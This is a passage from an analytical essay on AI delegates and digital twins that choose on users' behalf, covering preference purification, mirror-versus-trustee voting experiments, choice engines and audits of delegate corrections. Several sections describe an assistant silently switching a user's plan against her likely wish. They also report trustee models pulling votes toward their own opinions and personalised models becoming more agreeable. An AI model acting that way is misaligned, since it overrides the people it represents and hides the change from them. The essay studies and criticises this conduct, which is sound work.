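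The method works best where people simply have the facts wrong. Someone who books a hotel believing its resort fee is optional has made a mistake that hardly anybody would dispute. Infante and colleagues give the similar example of some energy markets, where competing suppliers sell the same product at different prices and customers faced with complicated tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume these customers would rather pay less. A choice between green and cheap electricity is different, because the products differ in something people may care about.

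Sprenger (2026) distinguishes failing to understand what the options are from failing to choose the best of them. The first is much easier to detect. The woman with the lottery tickets and the man with the $10 offer both understand their options, since they can see the tickets and the split of the money. But the ticket problem may still be too complicated for some people to think through. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people were least likely to change choices that broke the three rules involving mixtures of lotteries, but couldn't tell whether people disagreed with those rules or found them hard to follow.

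The man may also have been angry, and an adviser could argue that anger impaired his ability to do what he intended. But it is hard to decide which feelings make a choice suspect. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They chose unhealthy snacks more often in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry. One could discard those choices because hunger distorted them, or discard the choices people made just after lunch because people who are full find it hard to imagine being hungry. Infante and colleagues use this experiment to argue that an inconsistency doesn't show which of the choices was wrong.

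### Is there a rational person underneath?

All of these tests can encourage the idea that everyone has consistent preferences hidden by their mistakes. Infante and colleagues call the attempt to recover them "preference purification", a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the supposed shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the agent inside forms its preferences or why they would be consistent.

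One of their examples is a well-known experiment with coffee mugs. People who could choose between a mug and some money typically valued the mug at $3.12, while people who had already been given the mug and could sell it typically valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for the mug's value to depend on whether people already own it, but neither price is clearly the mistake. Perhaps people have no settled value for a mug until someone asks what it's worth to them.

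In one thought experiment, Joe eats in a cafeteria, where he is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. The cake's position might also affect someone just like Joe but with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and perfect self-control. Seeing a cake can make a person want it, and wanting it isn't an error in reasoning. So removing every error of reasoning might leave someone whose choices still depend on the situation.

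The objection matters most when one person chooses for another. Infante and colleagues discuss a 2001 proposal by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers don't fit expected utility. Under the proposal, the doctor would estimate how the patient weights probabilities and how much more heavily the patient weighs losses than gains, remove both as biases, and choose with what remains. If the doctor did this for the woman with the lottery tickets, her r(p) = p² would become r(p) = p, and she would lose her certain $500,000. According to Buchak, the doctor would have removed part of what the woman cares about.

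The simplest reply from defenders of purification is that some mistakes are obvious, as Infante and colleagues concede for the energy tariffs. The customer's goal there is clear, and correcting the mistake doesn't require a theory of a hidden self.

A deeper reply is that purified preferences are a standard for judging choices and need not exist inside anybody. A proofreader can correct a letter without believing that a perfect version of it exists in the writer's mind. Hausman defines a preference as a person's ranking of the options after considering everything they think relevant. On that definition, someone can fall short of their own standard without having an inner agent that meets it. Beck reports in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that proponents of purification usually deny that it requires an inner rational agent. Infante and colleagues answer in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016)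 that Hausman's defence still implicitly relies on one.

The comparison with proofreading only partly supports the defenders, because the mug has no agreed correct price the way a word has an agreed correct spelling. Even if Joe considered everything he thinks relevant about the cake, he might still reach a different conclusion depending on whether it was at the front or back of the counter.

Another reply is to let people make their own corrections, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. This needs no assumption about their underlying preferences, since the evidence is what they do when they see the conflict. But a revised choice is also made in a particular situation, and Slovic and Tversky's two experiments suggest that a different situation could have led to a different revision. A revision is still better evidence than the original choice when the person has heard both sides and keeps to it later,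 but neither of the main experiments tested that.

The objection is therefore strong for the mug and the Allais choices, where several consistent answers are possible and nothing about the person seems to single one out. It is weak when someone has missed a fact relevant to a goal they clearly have.

### Reading a twin as the "true" user

An over-rational digital twin can easily look like the rational agent inside the shell. It has the user's opinions and history, but the starting plan doesn't sway it, and it remembers what a resort fee is. A user might reasonably wonder whether the twin chooses what they would want if they were thinking clearly.

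However, nobody made the twin by removing the user's errors. Experiments by Peng and colleagues showed that a twin can resemble its underlying model more than its user, so if a twin is consistent where its user isn't, the consistency may have nothing to do with the user.

In the Allais choices, a twin that always prefers the safer lottery, like those in Twin-2K-500, would take Gambles 1 and 3, while one that follows expected value would take Gambles 2 and 4. Both are more consistent than a woman who takes Gambles 1 and 4, but they can't both be her true self. Which one she gets would depend on the model her delegate uses.

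A twin's disagreement can still give its user a reason to reconsider. A twin that chooses the same electricity plan whatever the starting point could alert the customer that her own choice depended on it, much as Nielsen and Rehbeck's screen did for their participants. She might then decide that she wants the cheaper plan, or that she cares enough about green electricity to choose it deliberately. (Her twin's choice doesn't settle whether a delegate has the authority to switch her without asking.) The man who refused $10 has less to learn from a twin that accepts it, because he already knew that $10 was more than nothing.

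## Who should decide what a delegate corrects, and how can they tell what it corrects now?

A delegate could switch the electricity customer to the cheaper plan even if nobody involved had wanted it to. Suppose a company builds an assistant to handle household bills, and picks a language model that is good at arithmetic and reading contracts so that the assistant won't misread tariffs. The customer lets the assistant read her old emails, fills in a questionnaire and asks it to choose as she would. When her contract comes up for renewal, nothing in her emails or answers is relevant to the choice of plan, so the assistant does what the underlying model would do anyway. It compares the prices and takes the cheaper plan.

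The company wanted a competent delegate, and the customer wanted one that represented her. Both wishes are reasonable, but where they lead to different choices, the model's own leanings in effect become the policy on which of her habits to respect. This account is an inference from several experiments, including those in which twins resembled their underlying model more than their humans. None of the experiments traced a correction from a company's choice of model to a customer's bill.

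In the lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang found that a person's past choices and written instructions led to different predictions in 25% of cases with Claude and 28% with GPT-5.4. The two models weighed them differently. So in about a quarter of cases, whoever chose the model also chose how much weight to give a person's instructions relative to their past choices.

### The case against unrequested corrections

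The customer asked the assistant to choose as she would, so her agreement to let it choose for her doesn't cover a switch she would have refused. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, accept that an AI system might sometimes do better to use its own judgement about what is good for someone, but argue that its users should be told explicitly when it does this.

She also can't easily contest the switch. Her bill shows which plan she has but not which one she would have chosen, so she may never notice. If she asks the assistant for its reasons, it can give a good one, since the plan is cheaper. This is also an inference, though Project Deal gives it some support, because people there hardly noticed when a weaker agent got them worse deals.

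Another objection is that a delegate makes the largest changes for people who differ most from the model. Match rates in the lottery experiment were lower for people with more reversals, and twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. Some of this is unavoidable. A spell-checker also changes more for people who spell badly, and that isn't unfair. It becomes unfair when the delegate removes a value rather than a mistake. Delegates may also reduce variety. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) reports that agents based on language models make people's choices less distinctive and less diverse.

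It's also unclear who would be responsible for a bad correction. The company could truthfully say that it never told the assistant to ignore starting plans, and the firm that trained the model could truthfully say that it sold a general-purpose tool. Both could also point out that the customer asked an AI system to choose for her.

### The case for them

Copying people's biases is also a policy. If a delegate keeps whatever plan was preselected, the supplier that preselected it has made the decision, and a supplier that knew this would preselect its most profitable plan. So a delegate that refuses to correct the customer doesn't necessarily leave the decision with her. (This is again an inference, and it applies mainly to biases that sellers can exploit.)

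Human agents correct people too. A good accountant claims a deduction that the client forgot. Fulay and colleagues quote Edmund Burke, who told Bristol voters in 1774 that a representative betrays them if he gives up his own judgement for their opinion. But a client can question an accountant or hire another, and accountants differ. One accountant's odd views about risk affect a few hundred people, but a similar bias in a popular model could affect millions in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues raise this concern about trustee-like systems, which they think could concentrate power in the companies that provide models.

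Users might also approve of a correction once they saw it. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people changed their choices in nearly half of the cases where they had broken a rule they accepted. But Park and colleagues found that people were much less willing to let an adviser act for them than to consult it. Neither study asked people whether they wanted to keep a correction their own delegate had made.

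### Mirrors and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about whether representatives should vote as their constituents would or act as trustees and use their own judgement about what is good for the constituents. Most research on digital twins scores them against what people said or did, and so assumes that they should mirror people. There is a good case for mirroring, since the user has to live with the delegate's decisions and can at least predict them if it decides as the user would.

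Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles with 100 imaginary American voters, whose biographies they generated with GPT-4o. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, voted for these people on policies. As a mirror, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it rated from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no" in each of the next six five-year periods. A formula then combined the six ratings for each option:

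total = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee voted for the option with the higher total. When α is 1, all 30 years count equally, and when it is smaller, later years count less. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term rating.

Suppose a model rates a "yes" at 30 for the first five years, 45 for the next five and 60 after that, and a "no" at 50 throughout. With α = 0.5, "yes" totals about 81 and "no" about 98, so the trustee votes no. With α = 1, "yes" totals 315 and "no" totals 300, so it votes yes. A voter who could set α would control how much weight their trustee gave to later years, but the model would still supply the ratings.

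The researchers also asked each model for its own view of each policy, without mentioning a voter. The table shows how often votes on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage, matched that view.

| | Mirror | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
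| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The trustees moved towards the models' own opinions, which were mostly liberal. Republicans' votes changed most, partly because they started much further from those opinions than Democrats' votes, which had little room to move closer.

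Trustees generally moved towards the experts' views on five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and fluoride in drinking water. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees make better-informed decisions where experts agree, but more biased ones where experts disagree.

However, the models' own views matched the experts' on all five subjects. A trustee that replaced each voter's opinion with the model's would have produced the same improvement, so the experiment can't distinguish this from good judgement about the voter's interests. The improvement is also fragile. GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts on tariffs in 64% of votes as a mirror but only 3% as a trustee, apparently because its ratings depended on how the proposal was worded.

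Fulay and colleagues stress that the voters were also invented, so nobody could ask a real Republican whether the trustee had served their interests or whether the mirror had been a caricature.

### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more optimistic about AI systems that correct people. In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he proposes systems that help consumers overcome missing information and behavioural biases. They are meant to reduce "internalities", the costs that people impose on their future selves, such as the excessive electricity bills of someone who bought a cheap fridge. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants these systems to personalise their help and leave people largely free to choose.

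Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity while making people better off. But a choice engine is openly meant to help people choose better, and Sunstein imagines a law that authorises or requires it, so the argument doesn't defend unrequested corrections. The customer with the household assistant asked for a representative and unknowingly got something like a choice engine.

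Whoever designs the engine must also make a difficult decision about which costs it should count. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave new world?*, adds that engines might take account of externalities, the costs that people impose on others. To correct the electricity customer for choosing by default, an engine that counts only her bill would recommend the cheaper plan, while one that also counts pollution might recommend the green one.

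Sunstein acknowledges that choice engines may have biases of their own, including ones that people don't have, and that self-interested companies may use them to exploit consumers. In *Brave New World?*, an earlier version of that article, Sunstein (2024) notes that some people would pay not to receive reports on their home energy use. An honest service that sends them such reports may still leave them worse off, even if they save electricity.

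In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord replies that the freedom to opt out isn't enough. Sunstein's engines steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free from bias, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. McCord argues that the engine itself will define bias, and that people will feel more rational when they have only moved closer to the engine's standard of rationality. His objection is too sweeping for the resort fee, where the customer's goal is obvious whoever builds the engine, but it is serious for the electricity plan, where the designer has to choose what to count.

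McCord also argues that people learn to judge by judging. Someone who accepts an engine's recommendations for ten years can still opt out, but may no longer be able to tell when they should. McCord expects this to happen mostly to people who never had much practice at weighing options, and expects others to use the engine as a tool. The essay cites a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48% higher on mathematics practice problems, then 17% lower on an exam without it. This evidence is indirect, because learning mathematics is different from choosing insurance. Many people would also be happy never to learn how to compare tariffs.

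### Helping the user decide

A delegate can't simply copy a user whose preferences conflict. Ellis and Huang point out that people's choices may diverge from what they say they want, for example because they give in to immediate rewards or want to make a good impression. It is then unclear which an agent should match. They cite Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose theory of this problem on online platforms gives each user an impulsive side and a deliberate side. A platform that measures only how long people stay can end up serving the impulsive side, even if its operators sincerely want to make users happy.

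Suppose a man watches 50 minutes of short clips whenever an app offers them, and is later glad of only 10 of those minutes. When it offers a documentary, he watches for 30 minutes and is later glad of all 30. A delegate that copies him picks the clips, because he spends more time on them. A trustee might pick the documentary because he is glad of more of that time, but it would have to assume that his later judgement counts for more than his choice in the moment. Kleinberg and colleagues make this assumption, which is plausible for an evening of clips but less plausible when applied to every pleasure people feel guilty about.

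The system could instead tell him about the conflict and help him think it through, which is called co-reasoning. OpenAI took a similar approach in October 2026 when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly have to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new section covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to understand what someone wants.

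Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning in the revised Spec that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of theirs. The model can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's actual decision.

For the electricity customer, this seems to mean that GPT should tell her she is on the green plan only because she started there, and then let her choose, rather than switch her plan because it predicts she would agree.

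It is less certain that the rule would prevent unrequested corrections, because it applies only when a model detects a difference between what the user asked for and what they might want on reflection. The household assistant detected none, because it took the cheaper plan without first working out that the customer would have stayed. To follow the rule, it would need to predict her actual choice accurately, which digital twins often fail to do.

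The rule has other limits. The Spec covers only OpenAI's models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can change, and that OpenAI admits its models don't fully follow it yet. Mowshowitz says many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

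Co-reasoning addresses McCord's worry about practice better than silent correction does, since the user still weighs the options. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, a version of ChatGPT that gave students hints instead of answers largely avoided the drop in exam scores. But helping people reflect can influence their conclusions. People who read arguments about the Allais choices moved in either direction, depending on what they had chosen and which argument they read. A delegate that always explained the case for saving money, and never the case for green electricity, would still largely be making the decision for the user.

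### How to find out what a delegate corrects

Users and developers can't decide whether to allow corrections they don't know about, and a match rate won't reveal them. An audit has to measure how much an irrelevant detail changes the user's choices and how much it changes the delegate's choices for that user. If preselecting an option makes the user 25 percentage points more likely to take it but makes the delegate only 5 points more likely, the delegate has removed most of the default effect.

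The auditor should write new scenarios, with different products, prices and order of information, because a model can reproduce the results of famous experiments described in its training data.

The user should answer without help. If the delegate has been choosing for her for a year, her recent record partly reflects its tendencies rather than her own, so comparing the delegate with that record would make it look more faithful to her than it is.

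She should also answer some of the questions again a few weeks later, to show how often she disagrees with herself. If she repeats 80% of her answers, a delegate that disagrees with her 20% of the time may have corrected nothing. A match rate well above 80% would suggest that the delegate has removed some of the noise in her answers.

The auditor then gives the delegate the same scenarios, without the user's answers to them, and repeats this with the same model but no information about the user. Fulay and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both included a comparison of this kind. Here are some invented results for a woman and her delegate:

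| | Takes the option when it is preselected | Takes it when it isn't | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 70% | 45% | 25 points |
| Her delegate | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| The same model without her data | 54% | 50% | 4 points |

The delegate appears to have the model's default effect, not the woman's. If the model had shown a 25-point effect without her data and her delegate had shown only 5 points, the likelier explanation would be that something in her data or instructions had reduced the effect.

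*Choice via AI* (2026) proposes a theory that could support another kind of test, which checks whether an agent's choices are consistent with each other and with the preferences of the person it acts for. The theory also allows for an agent that misinterprets which options are available. An auditor should rule out misinterpretation early, because a delegate that leaves the green plan after misreading its price is making an error rather than correcting one.

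An audit like this measures what a delegate changes, but it can't show whether the user's original choice was a mistake. Economists and philosophers disagree about the tests for that.

### Why one person isn't enough

The invented result for the woman is much less certain than it looks. Suppose she made 40 choices with the option preselected and 40 without, taking it 28 times and 18 times. The standard error, which measures how much the 25-point difference would typically vary by chance, is

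√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.107

or 10.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 25, from about 4 to 46 points. So after 80 choices, the auditor knows that defaults probably influence her but not whether the influence is slight or enormous.

The auditor needs the difference between her effect and the delegate's, which is even harder to estimate. If the delegate also makes 40 choices of each kind, the 20-point gap between them has an interval from about −10 to 50. Running the delegate thousands of times is easy, but it narrows the interval only to about −1 to 41, because most of the uncertainty comes from her choices. To measure her own default effect to within 5 points, she would have to make about 700 choices of each kind. Few people would do this, and those who tried would probably get bored and start answering carelessly.

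An auditor can get a much more accurate estimate by pooling data from many users. Suppose 200 users each make four choices with an option preselected and four without. Even if the true effect varies between users with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the estimate of the average effect would be accurate to within about 5 points. That would be enough to show whether a delegate removes most of its users' default effects.

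The pooled result also improves the estimate for each person. Suppose the average effect among the 200 users is 10 points. The woman's own result of 25 should then count for

15² ÷ (15² + 10.7²) ≈ 0.66

of her estimate, with the group's average making up the rest. This gives 0.66 × 25 + 0.34 × 10 ≈ 20 points. The more choices she makes herself, the more her own result counts.

But an average can hide opposite changes in different users. If a delegate removes 20 points of bias from half its users and adds 20 points to the other half, the average change is zero. An audit should therefore report results separately for groups that the delegate may treat differently, such as people with less education, and for people who showed strong and weak effects in an earlier test. The test has to be earlier because people who show a strong effect partly by chance will show a weaker one next time, even without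 a delegate. The developer should also repeat the audit whenever it changes the underlying model.

### Settings and their costs

Users seem the right people to decide what a delegate corrects, since they bear the consequences and they disagree about what they want. But they can only decide if the developer first measures the corrections and describes them in ordinary language, for instance by saying that the delegate usually ignores which plan was preselected. The customer could then choose between settings like these:

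| Setting | What the delegate does about her green plan |
|---|---|
| Copy | Keeps it, as she would have |
| Flag | Keeps it, but tells her what she could save |
| Correct within limits | Switches her if the change fits rules that she has approved |

A delegate that copies its user repeats the user's expensive mistakes and rewards sellers who profit from those mistakes. Copying is also hard, because models often fall back on their own default tendencies and the available remedies are imperfect. A developer therefore shouldn't label a setting "copy" until an audit supports the label.

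A detailed record of the user can also make a model more agreeable. Zewe, in *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot for two weeks, sending about 90 queries each. Four of the five models that the researchers tested became more agreeable when given the users' conversations as context, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. An agreeable delegate wouldn't necessarily choose as the user would. It might approve a purchase that the user would have decided against by the next morning. The researchers suggest that developers could let users moderate the personalisation.

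Flagging mistakes takes up the user's attention. Suppose a delegate handles 200 small choices a month, and the user would make a mistake in 10 of them. It flags 8 of these, but also wrongly flags 19 of the other 190. She gets 27 messages, most of them pointless, and after a few months she may approve or dismiss them all without reading. Wording also affects what she decides: "You could save $90 a year" and "You could leave your renewable supplier" describe the same switch, but will probably get different answers.

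A delegate that makes corrections within limits saves her time but will sometimes override something she cares about. It would be safest to limit it to mistakes that hardly anyone would dispute, such as paying more for an identical product or overlooking a fee. She could also cap the amount of each correction and require that she can undo it. The cap isn't enough, because 40 bad corrections of $50 each could cost her $2,000 in a year. She would also get less practice at making these choices, and she may set the limits badly, since people are poor at predicting what an AI agent will do.

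Many users will never change the setting, so the developer will decide for them by choosing the default. A reasonable default would be for the delegate to flag choices that are expensive or hard to undo, make the rest as the user would, and correct mistakes only where the user has asked it to. That would leave many small mistakes uncorrected, and users who would gladly have had them corrected would bear the consequences.
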